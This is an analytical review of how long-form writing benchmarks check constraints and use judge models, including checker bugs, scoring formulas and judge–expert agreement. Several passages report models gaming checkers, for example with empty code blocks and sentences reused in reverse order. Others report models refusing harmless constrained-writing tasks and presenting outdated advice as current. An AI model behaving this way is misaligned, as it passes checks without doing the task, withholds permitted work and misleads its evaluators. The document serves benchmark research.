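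The audit also covered only 100 cases across 59 constraint types, fewer than two per type on average, so it could easily miss a faulty checker for a single type. The acrostic checker may be an example. The CAPITU prompt defines the acrostic by the first letter of each line, but according to the paper, the checker uses the first letter of each sentence. The two agree only when every line is one sentence.

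### False passes that a small sample can miss

A larger search found false passes, mostly in a few checks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints each, drawn from 36 types and all checked by code. Vasileva then searched all the passing answers for signs that models had exploited a gap in the rules.

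One constraint required a set number of code blocks. In 82.4% of the answers that passed, the blocks had nothing between their opening and closing marks. This was true of every passing answer from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper's specification requires non-empty blocks, so either the checker's code or the specification is wrong. Another constraint required sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards, such as 5, 9 and 5 words. In 19.4% of passes, the model had reused its sentences in reverse order, which guarantees matching lengths. Unlike the answers with empty blocks, these meet the requirement as worded, but few people would want to read them.

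Vasileva also tested the checkers with 444 prompts that no text could satisfy, for example by banning the letter "e" and requiring the word "telephone". No model passed all the constraints on any of them, which shows that at least one checker caught a violation each time. The paper goes too far in calling the checkers airtight, because the test doesn't show that every checker was right, and checkers in the same study accepted the empty code blocks.

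### When the checker changes

Editing a deterministic checker's code can change its verdict on the same text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an example in *COMPLEXIF*. Part of their benchmark consists of 1,245 conversations, each with one to three constraints checked by code. To make sure that every task was possible, they had a strong model write up to eight answers and kept the task only if at least one answer passed all its checks. They took the constraints and checkers from an existing benchmark, IFBench. When they later updated the checkers to the latest IFBench code, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed.

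Xu and colleagues kept the three tasks and counted them as failures for every model. This lowers scores by at most 0.24 points and can't change a ranking. But two versions of the same program had returned opposite results for identical texts and constraints. Readers therefore can't tell whether two papers reporting IFBench scores used the same test unless both papers give the version of the code they ran.

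Requiring a passing answer removes tasks whose checker rejects everything. It can also show that a constraint is hard rather than broken. One constraint asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2, so it can be done, although the other 12 models failed it in all 369 attempts. The requirement doesn't catch false passes, and tasks whose checker accepts too much are more likely to survive it.

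Xu and colleagues also guarded against the mismatches seen in IFEval. A language model rewrote each constraint to fit naturally into the conversation, and a program discarded the task if any number or quoted phrase had changed. This check would catch a change from 400 words to 500, but by itself it would miss a change from "at least 6" to "less than 6", because the number stays the same.

Four IFBench constraints were removed altogether. The checker for one of them, on nested bullet points, rejects any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker. Asterisks are often used to mark bold text, so a long report with a perfect list would fail because of one bold word in its introduction.

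### Finding the answer

A checker has to find the answer before testing it, because models often surround their answers with other text, such as notes on how they plan to meet the constraints. Vasileva's program looks for tags that mark the start and end of the answer, and uses the last pair if there are several. If there are no tags, it checks everything the model wrote.

Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of its responses. (The paper later gives 47% as the share without usable tags, which would make the problem slightly smaller.) In the untagged responses, the program checked the model's reasoning along with its answer, and many constraints failed together. When the program checked the answer alone, the answer tended to meet every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore ranked eleventh by the share of individual constraints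 met and third by the share of prompts with all constraints met. Vasileva attributes the narrow gap between its two scores to the tags rather than to special skill at combining constraints.

A limit on output length can have an even larger effect. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus often used up its tokens on reasoning before finishing an answer, and it ranked tenth. It ranked second when the limit was raised to 16,384. The published ranking uses the higher limit for this model and the lower one for all the others.

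A response can fail the banned-letter check for several reasons. Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures of this check by cause. In 4,022 of them, the model tried to write the text and used the forbidden letter. In 989, it declined the task, and its explanation contained the letter. In 210, it used the letter when restating the rule before starting, as in "no letter k". The remaining 46 came from the way the code handled capital letters. Almost a quarter of the failures therefore don't show a model losing track of the letter while writing. The share was far higher for GPT-5.2, where 443 of 493 failures were refusals.

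Headings cause similar trouble. A CAPITU prompt required an answer that began with the word "Observando". Claude Haiku 4.5 began both its heading and its first paragraph with that word, but the answer failed the strict check because its first character was the "#" that marks a heading. Vasileva's program strips heading marks before checking, so it would have passed the same opening. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but someone who asked for a report that starts with a particular word would probably prefer Vasileva's.

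Long reports depend on these decisions more than short answers do, because many of their constraints concern sections. IFEval avoids much of the difficulty by specifying the markers in its prompts, such as "Section 1" and "Section 2", or six asterisks between two answers, so the code can search for those exact strings. Ordinary reports have headings in many styles. A program that searches for "#" will find no sections in a report with bold headings, and will then mark every requirement that refers to a section as failed. A program that searches for "Section 2" may count the cross-reference "as Section 2 explains" as a new section.

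Counting sentences is no easier. CAPITU's checker splits text at the punctuation that ends a sentence, so it can count an extra sentence after an abbreviation such as "approx." A program that makes one error in every 200 sentences would miscount about 3% of texts with 7 sentences, but 39% of texts with 100, which is roughly the length of a 2,000-word report. At that length, requirements on every sentence or every paragraph are more common than requirements for an exact number of sentences, which are rare.

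One such error can also affect several verdicts. Of the 36 constraints in Vasileva's study, 14 depend on sentence structure. Failures of the sentence-count and acrostic checks had a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together), compared with an average of 0.07 for all pairs of constraints. Vasileva attributes the higher correlation mostly to models writing the wrong number of sentences, but a program that split the text wrongly would produce the same pattern. Someone who sees five failed constraints on a long report should therefore first check whether they share a cause.

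A checker's verdict can depend on how it defines a word. In one ComplexIF task, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker marked this as a failure. A checker that splits words at hyphens, as the LIFEBench word counter does, would have passed it.

### Combining code with a judge model

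Code can check little of a report's content or tone, so many benchmarks split the checks between code and a judge model. In the second part of ComplexIF, code checks 2,044 of the 10,003 requirements, such as whether the answer contains an emoji, and a judge model checks the other 7,959, such as whether the answer keeps a playful tone. NSVIF, a verifier from January 2026, also combines logic with a language model.

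A hybrid checker can also make errors when it decides which method handles each requirement. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the original requirements as suitable for code or for a judge. A wrong label can send a word count to a model that can only estimate it, or leave a string search to decide whether an article "mentions the cost", which causes the problem described earlier with "€41m".

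Some requirements suit neither programs nor judge models. Xu and colleagues removed 462 requirements (4.4% of the original list) about earlier turns of the conversation, such as whether the first response had included something, because the benchmark scores only the final response. A judge model would still have returned a yes or no for each, whereas a program usually stops with an error when input is missing.

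### Passing every check with a poor text

Even a flawless checker tests only the constraints that somebody wrote down. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model asked for an 80-word summary of the novel *Dom Casmurro* could write "resumo" ("summary") 80 times and pass. The flood-barrier report could have five headings, the correct cost and no loaded words, and still leave out why the town needed a barrier.

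A case from ComplexIF shows the same problem in a less contrived text. The instructions required Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as a social media adviser whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to admit this limit when asked about later trends. Asked what was popular in June 2024, it wrote a lively answer with hashtags and an emoji, and presented its advice as the latest available. Code could check only the emoji requirement, which the answer met. Two judge models marked the answer down for failing to admit the limit.

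Models that do well on code-checked constraints also tend to do well on other requirements, at least while their developers don't train for only one of the two. Across the 14 models in ComplexIF, the ranking on code-checked constraints and the ranking on the mostly judge-checked requirements had a correlation of 0.92. But this correlation is based on averages over more than a thousand tasks, and it gives little reason to trust a particular report because it passed the code checks.

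CAPITU addresses the repeated-word problem with an optional second score, for which GPT-4o-mini judges the text's coherence. The final score gives two-thirds of the weight to the constraints and one-third to coherence. If the only constraint is a length of exactly 80 words, meaningless text of that length still gets 0.67, while a good summary of 81 words gets 0.33. The judge gave every model an average coherence score above 91%. Bonás and colleagues suspect that it may be missing real differences in quality, but they did not compare its scores with human ones.

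## How a judge model is asked for a score

A judge model's score depends on the prompt as well as the text being scored. The prompt sets what the judge reads, which questions it answers and what form the answers take. A formula then turns the answers into a number. Benchmarks for long outputs differ at each of these steps, so two scores called "quality" can measure different things.

Much of the cost of scoring a long text comes from input tokens. A 10,000-word report is about 15,000 tokens, and the judge model has to process all of them again for each question asked separately.

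### The same six dimensions for every text

In LongBench-Write, GPT-4o reads the request and the whole generated text, then gives the text a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions: relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Bai and colleagues describe only the two ends of each scale, so the judge has to infer what the scores in between mean. For coherence, a 5 means a clear structure with smooth connections and a 1 means no coherence at all. The prompt also tells the judge to be as strict as possible and to write a short analysis before scoring. The quality score is the average of the six scores, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

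The score depends on how the judge's marks are converted. VOLTBench uses the same prompt as LongBench-Write, but its figures fit a different scale. Almost all the averages that Bai and colleagues report for single dimensions in LongBench-Write fit a scale on which a mark of 1 earns 0 points. The main results in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* fit a percentage of the 30 available marks, so a text with the lowest mark in every dimension still gets 20%. A text with six 4s would therefore score 75 in LongBench-Write and 80% in VOLTBench.

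This protocol needs only one call to score every dimension. Its main weakness is that the average can hide large differences between texts. GLM-4-9B-chat and LongWriter-9B-DPO, a model trained for long writing, have almost the same quality score (85.5 and 85.4), but LongWriter-9B-DPO scores 7 points higher for breadth and depth and about 3 points lower for both coherence and clarity.

The accuracy mark is also less reliable than its name suggests, because the judge gets no sources. It can catch only errors that contradict what it learned in training or something else in the text it is given. It would probably catch a wrong date for the French Revolution. If the flood-barrier report gave the cost as 14 million euros instead of 41 million, the judge could catch the error only because the request states the right figure.

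*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps fixed dimensions without making the judge read everything at once. The judge compares each section of a text with the outline for that section. Separate prompts cover repetition and consistency, which a judge that sees one section at a time would miss, and a formula handles length. Scoring by section makes it harder for one good section to hide a bad one, but it only works if the benchmark has an outline.

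### Criteria written for each request

Fixed dimensions can't cover the particular demands of a request, such as the neutral tone of the flood-barrier report. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write five new criteria for every request. The current version has 1,000 requests in 100 subject areas, from patents to podcast scripts. Claude 3.7 wrote its criteria, and human annotators then reviewed them.

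Each criterion has a name, a description and standards for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. For the flood-barrier report, one criterion might be "Neutrality". A text that gives the views of supporters and critics in equally plain language would earn 9–10, and one that repeatedly takes sides would earn 3–4. The judge reads the request, the text and one criterion, then returns a whole-number score from 1 to 10 with reasons citing specific passages. The final score is the average of the five criterion scores.

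Judging a 10,000-word report this way takes five calls and more than 75,000 input tokens. To reduce the cost, Wu, Mei and colleagues trained a small judge model for this one task, called a critic, on about 155,000 examples that Claude 3.7 had scored. The critic has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it is much cheaper to run than a leading commercial model. It also learned to reproduce Claude 3.7's scores, including any systematic errors in them. The examples used WritingBench's own requests and criteria, so there is less reason to trust the critic on other requests.

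Tailored criteria make scores harder to compare across requests, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. GPT-4o averaged 8.0 on criteria about style and 6.8 on criteria about length. A request with three style criteria would tend to produce a higher score than one with three length criteria, even if the model performed at its usual level on both. This matters little when ranking models that all answer the same requests, but it matters more when someone reads a score of 8 as a fixed level of quality.

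The judge also looks only for what the five criteria cover. If none of them mentions the cost of the barrier, a wrong figure may not lower the score. The critic also handles length requirements poorly, and the first version of the paper reports reduced precision on word counts for individual sections. In one example, the request was for four advertising lines for a pet salon, each with its own word range. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart" where the request called for 10 to 15 words. The other three lines were also too short, and a short script would have caught all four errors.

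Another limit, of 2,048 tokens, applies to the critic's input in the first version of the paper but to the critic's output in the second. The second version is more plausible, because the requests alone average more than 1,500 tokens, so an input cap would leave room for only a few hundred words of the text being scored. The code is worth checking before using the critic on long reports, since the critic can return a normal-looking score even when its input includes only the opening of the text.

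### A checklist with weights

Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelloBench* that neither people nor language models are good at giving a long text one overall score, but that both can answer specific questions about it. Their benchmark has 647 tasks in 38 subcategories, and each subcategory has its own checklist of four to six yes-or-no questions.

A plain average would treat every question as equally important. To avoid this, Que and colleagues had five annotators answer the checklists for texts by four models and also give each text an overall score. They then used linear regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum to data, to find the weights that best reproduce the overall scores:

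overall score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the answer to one question and each w is that question's weight. Once the weights are fixed, GPT-4o replaces the annotators. It reads the task, the text and the full checklist, and grades each item 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 instead of just yes or no.

Suppose the checklist for the flood-barrier report has four items with these invented weights.

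| Item | Weight | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the five sections | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| States the correct cost | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Keeps a neutral tone | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Explains why the town needs the barrier | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

HelloBench then subtracts 75, the level it treats as acceptable, and multiplies the result by 4. The report's total of 80 becomes 20 on a scale from −300 to 100. If the judge had given no points for tone, the total would have been 70 and the published score −20. Gaps between models in HelloBench's tables are therefore four times as large as the gaps in the underlying grades.

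Que and colleagues put all the questions into one call to save resources, so a 10,000-word report costs about as much to judge as it does in LongBench-Write. But the judge's answer to one question can influence its answer to the next, so a low grade early on may lower several others.

The weights come from people's reactions to fairly short texts, written by four models. The paper's main results include lengths for three of the four, which average between about 850 and 1,400 words when a task sets no word count. Repetition might matter much more to a reader at 10,000 words than at 1,000, but its weight is the same at both lengths. Items written for a whole subcategory also can't specify the facts that a particular report needs.

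### Checking claims one by one

The protocols so far assess a text's qualities. Another approach checks a text's factual claims one by one against a source. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) did this for biographies. A language model breaks each biography into short statements that each contain one fact, and a second step checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports.

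The sentence "The barrier cost 41 million euros and took three years to build" contains two claims. If the cost is right and the construction time is wrong, scoring each claim separately gives the sentence 50%, while a judge scoring the whole sentence would have to call it either true or false.

A percentage of this kind rewards a text for making few claims. A report with three correct statements gets 100%, while one with 40 correct statements out of 50 gets 80%. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with web searches and can be combined with a score that corrects for this. The score uses a number K, the count of supported facts that a reader would want:

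- precision = supported claims / (supported + unsupported claims)
- recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
- final score = the harmonic mean of precision and recall

If K is 100, the report with 40 correct claims out of 50 has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, which gives a score of 53. The report with three correct claims has a recall of 3% and scores 6. The choice of K greatly affects the score and brings a kind of length target back into a measure of accuracy.

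Claim checking takes the most work of these protocols on a long text. If a 10,000-word report makes one claim every 20 words, it has 500 claims, and each needs at least one check and possibly several searches. VeriFastScore (Rajendhran et al., 2025) reduces this work by training a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, using search results collected beforehand. However, that model has to do several jobs at once and process a lot of evidence.

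Even perfect claim checking measures only part of a report's quality. Shuffling the paragraphs would leave most of the claims true. A report can also mislead with true statements, for example by listing every benefit of the flood barrier and none of the objections. Recall doesn't solve this, because K counts supported facts regardless of their importance.

### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

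Some benchmarks ask the judge which of two texts is better instead of asking for an absolute score. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) introduces Arena-Write, which has 100 writing instructions and compares each model's texts with those of six baseline models. It summarises the win rates as Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. With one comparison for each instruction and baseline, the judge has to read 600 pairs of long texts per model.

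A rating based on pairwise comparisons is only meaningful within the group of models compared. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes a short-story benchmark that switched to this method. Until August 2025, seven judge models answered a 16-question rubric about each story, and the benchmark reported the average on a scale from 0 to 10. Later versions compare pairs of stories, so a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its own stories stay the same. Epoch AI stopped updating its data to avoid mixing the two kinds of score.

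Choosing the better of two reports may be easier than deciding whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. But the better report can still be bad, and a rating based on wins doesn't show that.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

Under the prompt that LongBench-Write and VOLTBench share, the judge need not consider whether the text meets the requested length. This makes sense for LongBench-Write, which already measures length with a formula and averages the length and quality scores to get its final score. If the judge also deducted marks for a short text, the same fault would count twice.

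The instruction can't completely remove length from the judgment, because the top mark for breadth and depth requires "a lot of information", which is hard to fit into 200 words. But breadth and depth make up only a sixth of the score, and a short text can do well on the other five dimensions.

In one VOLTBench task, models had to write a novel of 100 chapters. The length scores imply a target of about 20,000 words. The table shows the results for two models, one of which was also tested with a decoding method that stops it from ending early. The last two columns combine the length and judge scores in the two ways described earlier.

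| Model | Average words | Length accuracy | Judge's score | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 0.9% | 88.7% | 44.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 2.2% | 86.7% | 44.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, forced to continue | 15,651 | 78.3% | 86.7% | 82.5 | 82.3 |

The judge's scores are consistent with the instruction, though they look absurd as marks for writing a novel. A 176-word opening can be relevant, coherent, clear and pleasant to read, and it has little room for mistakes. The judge could have given it the lowest mark, 1, for breadth and depth and still produced a score of 86.7%, because 5 on each of the other five criteria would bring the total to 26 out of 30.

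Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two chapters on average, when the request specified 100. The instruction covers only the length requirement, so a strict judge could still have lowered the relevance mark for the missing chapters. But an average of 88.7% means that the texts lost only 3.4 of 30 marks across all six dimensions, which leaves little room for that penalty as well as one for thinness. The judge may have treated the number of chapters as part of the length.

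Such a score rates only the text the model wrote, so it doesn't measure success at the task. A score of 88.7% for a 176-word response to a request for a novel doesn't mean that the request was 88.7% fulfilled. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its quality comparison because the texts are too short, but it includes Qwen2.5-7B, whose average of 445 words is also only about 2% of the target.

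In the table, forcing the model to continue brought the story much closer to the requested length, and the judge's score stayed at 86.7%. The equal scores don't show that quality stayed the same. The longer story has about 35 times as many words, so there are many more places where it could contradict itself or repeat a scene. The judge may have found few such faults, or it may have overlooked them.

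Combining the judge's score with a length score helps, but the ordinary average, which LongBench-Write uses, still gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost 45 points for writing less than 1% of a novel. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0 for length and 78.7 for quality, so its combined score would be 39.

The instruction to disregard length can also hide other faults. Bai and colleagues read GPT-4o's answers to the 58 requests for at least 2,000 words and, like the judge, disregarded whether they were long enough. They rated 20 as poor, and noted that GPT-4o often wrote only an outline when the request called for a very long text. When GPT-4o planned the text and wrote it section by section, only 5 answers were poor, but the judge's average for the same requests barely changed, from 89.4 to 88.9. Bai and colleagues were rating their own method, which may have made them generous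 to it. Even so, a judge should be able to tell an outline from a report without considering length.

HelloBench's results, by contrast, suggest that its judge gives lower scores to texts that fall short of the required length. On its open-ended writing tasks, GPT-4o averaged 1,121 words and scored 47.9 when the prompt gave no word count. When the prompt required at least 16,000 words, it averaged 1,368 words and scored −136.5. Before HelloBench's rescaling, that is a drop from 87 to 41 out of 100 for texts of similar length. Refusals may explain part of the drop, since some models declined the longest requests and offered an outline instead. If the judge does penalize the shortfall, HelloBench's "quality" score already includes some of what LongBench-Write measures separately.

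## Judges compared with experts

Two studies from 2026 compare judge models with people on long texts, and judges seem to be much better at checking a single rubric criterion than at matching experts' preferences. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a judge prefers the same text as the experts, and measured a mean accuracy of 0.56. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, which tests whether a judge can tell if a text meets one criterion. On research reports, their best judge reached 94.7% balanced accuracy, about the same as the human annotators. The two studies count errors differently, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

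### Preferring the same text as the experts

LongJudgeBench has 1,966 texts from six datasets, averaging 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They gave each judge the request alone, the request with a rubric, the request with a reference (such as an expert-written report), or all three. Twelve of the 32 resulting set-ups had an average accuracy above 0.60. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67.

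For most tasks, accuracy is the share of text pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the experts. In DeepResearch Bench, for example, the judge scores four reports on the same question, which gives six pairs. In VerifyBench, the judge instead reads a model's worked reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. The table averages the published accuracies over the eight judges.

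| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Request only | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports in Chinese | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports with tables and figures | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| SurGE | Structure of literature surveys | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| SurGE | Content of literature surveys | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
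| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | Correctness of a final answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MA | Insight in medical reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

References appear to help most overall, but about three-quarters of their gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference contains the right answer and the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Half of the VerifyBench texts are also shorter than 1,700 tokens. On the other datasets, excluding creative writing because it has no references, a reference raises mean accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.54.

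A rubric helps most on DeepResearch Bench, where it raises accuracy by 16 points, but it lowers accuracy on survey content and medical insight. Combining a rubric with a reference can also be worse than using either alone, as with survey structure. One possible reason is prompt length. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, and adding more material can push the prompt over a model's input limit.

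### Ties and failed calls

On RealDeepResearch, mean accuracy over all 32 set-ups was 0.45, and the worst set-up scored 0.24. Both figures are below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin, even though the judges' rankings correlated positively with the experts' in every set-up. Ties can explain both results. Chen and colleagues count a tie as an error unless the experts tied as well. A judge that scores reports from 0 to 10 often gives two of them the same score, while weighted averages of several experts' marks are seldom equal.

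The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Let C be the share of pairs in the right order, D the share in reversed order and T the share with a tie. If only one side has ties, then:

- C + D + T = 1
- τ_b = (C − D) / √(1 − T)

Here τ_b is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. Accuracy is C, so the two equations give D and T. The table shows the results for five set-ups.

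| Judge and setting | Dataset | Right order (accuracy) | τ_b | Reversed | Tied or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reference | RealDeepResearch | 24% | 0.20 | 12% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning, request only | RealDeepResearch | 39% | 0.27 | 19% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubric | RealDeepResearch | 57% | 0.24 | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, both | SurGE structure | 15% | −0.03 | 17% | 67% |
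| GPT-4o-mini, reference | SurGE content | 17% | −0.51 | 62% | 21% |

On RealDeepResearch, a judge's accuracy mostly reflects how often it picks a winner between two reports instead of giving a tie. GPT-4o-mini scored 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 57%, but when they picked a winner, they were right about 66% and 62% of the time, respectively. Adding a rubric raised mean accuracy on this dataset from 0.42 to 0.48, but mean τ_b stayed at about 0.22, so the rubric seems to have reduced ties without improving the ranking.

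Ties don't explain all of the disagreement between judges and experts. On survey content, GPT-4o-mini with a reference ordered more than half of the pairs opposite to the experts, even assuming that every missing pair was a failed call, and GPT-5.2 had negative correlations in all four settings. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The judges may have favored different qualities from the experts, or they may have applied the ranking in the wrong direction, since the experts used 1 for the best survey and 4 for the worst.

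These estimates treat averages over many topics as if they came from one large set of pairs. They also don't work for DeepResearch Bench, where an accuracy of 0.71 would imply a τ_b of at least 0.41 if the experts rarely tied. The published values average 0.33, so the correlations may come from a different set of pairs than the accuracy.

Some judges returned no verdict, either because the prompt was too long or because a safety policy blocked it. The blocked prompts were mainly RealDeepResearch questions about criminal law. Chen and colleagues count these failures as errors, which is reasonable for someone choosing a judge for immediate use but combines wrong verdicts with missing ones.

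The paper compares its overall mean of 0.56 with a random baseline of 0.5. That baseline suits creative writing, where the experts' labels have no ties and a judge that always picks the first text gets exactly half the comparisons right. If a judge ties on a share T of pairs and the experts don't tie, guessing on the rest would get (1 − T) / 2 of all comparisons right. With 42% ties, that is 29%, so the 39% in the second row of the table is well above chance. A judge that gives every report a random score of 7, 8 or 9 would get 33% right.

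VerifyBench has a different chance level again. A judge that approves every answer scores the share of answers that are correct, and the paper doesn't report that share. On the medical reviews, the scores are hard to tell apart from guessing because there are only 90 pairs. A judge that guessed would usually score between 0.40 and 0.60, and nearly all the set-ups fall in that range.

### Order, length and high marks

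In the pairwise tasks, Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of texts twice, once in each order. A judge's choices conflict if it picks the text in the same position both times. On creative writing, this happened with 10.6% of pairs for Kimi K2.6 and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, the rate ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. For creative writing, each contradictory pair counts as exactly half right, because one of the two verdicts must match the experts. Subtracting these pairs shows how good the consistent verdicts were, assuming that the judges never declared a tie:

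| Judge | Accuracy | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.56 | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 78.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.58 | 62.0% | 72% |

Kimi K2.6 was by far the most consistent of the three judges, but its consistent verdicts were hardly more accurate than GPT-4o-mini's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often gave conflicting verdicts on the same pair, but was the most accurate of the three when its verdicts matched. Running that judge twice on each pair and keeping only matching verdicts would therefore improve its accuracy, though it would leave most pairs undecided.

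The effect of length on judges' accuracy varied by dataset. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but peaked in the second-shortest group on DeepResearch Bench. It did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better with longer pieces, and it showed no clear pattern on medical reviews.

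Even the drop on SurGE may not be caused by length. One of its four surveys on each topic comes from a simple system and averages 2,156 tokens, while the other three average 23,000 to 47,000. The shorter pairs therefore usually include that one weak survey, which is probably easy to rank last. The longest pairs contain surveys from two elaborate automatic systems.

Two cases from the same study show that a judge can miss serious faults in a long answer. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, most of them on general topics such as command syntax and other software, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. In the second, the answer described the wrong streaming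 technology for about 14,000 tokens, and the same judge gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

The gap is almost the same in both cases (3.4 and 3.5 points), so Qwen3-Max may score everything higher than people do, which wouldn't change its ranking. The content is better evidence of a misjudgment, because a reader who wanted help with the orientation problem would have found very little.

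### One criterion at a time

RuVerBench contains 2,458 verdicts for a judge model to reproduce. Of these, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and the rest are on records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens. For a report, the judge reads the question, the report and one criterion, then answers yes or no. The criteria come from existing benchmarks and cover format, numbers, logic and facts. For a facts criterion, the judge decides whether the report contains a certain claim or piece of evidence and does not have to check the claim against outside sources.

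The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the 18 judges on research reports.

| Judge | Logic | Facts | Numbers | Format | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9 | 86.3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
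| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

Excluding the Llama model, which scored close to chance, the judges averaged 93.8% on format and 87.8% on logic. Overall scores can hide such differences. For example, GPT-5.4 nearly matched the leader on format and numbers but trailed it by 9 points on logic. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 came first with 89.4%.

The human reference of 94.5% needs careful interpretation because of how the final labels were produced. Hired annotators and an internal group labelled every item separately, and Peng and colleagues then settled the disagreements. When the two groups gave different yes-or-no answers, exactly one had to match the final label. They disagreed on 9.6% of all items, so their average plain accuracy had to be 95.2%, even if some of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

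If both groups made the same mistake, it became part of the answer key, and a judge that got the item right lost a point. The comparison therefore favors the humans, but the best judge still matched them. A new annotator whose labels were not used to create the key would probably score below 94.5%.

At a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, a judge still gets about two marks wrong in a report scored on 40 criteria. Peng and colleagues found two main causes of these errors. Sometimes the judge accepts partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. At other times the judge adds a requirement of its own, as when Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a suitable filter for copied code because the report didn't call the filter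 a necessary safeguard. The leading judges also tended to make different mistakes. On research reports, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average.

### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested changes to the judging procedure with six judges on a fifth of the data. On research reports, a prompt that told the judge to accept equivalent wording changed scores by between −2.5 and +2.4 points, and a stricter prompt that required explicit and complete coverage changed them by between −4.0 and +1.0. This part of the test had only about 320 criteria, so a 2-point difference represents six or seven verdicts, and most of these changes could be noise. On the coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt tuned for one judge may harm another.

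Putting several criteria into one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. On research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The largest losses came with three criteria per call rather than four, which again suggests some noise. On the coding records, GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five criteria per call, and every judge lost accuracy with four or five. HelloBench puts its whole checklist into one call, but its texts are much closer in length to the research reports than to the coding records. It is not safe to assume that batching is harmless for texts of tens of thousands of tokens.

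Majority voting runs the same judge several times and keeps the most common verdict. It added at most 1.2 points on research reports and up to 4.5 points on the coding records, where most of the gain came with the first three to five votes.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one call gives the right verdict on a particular criterion. If the calls are independent, the probability that a majority of k calls is right (with k odd) is:

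P(k) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

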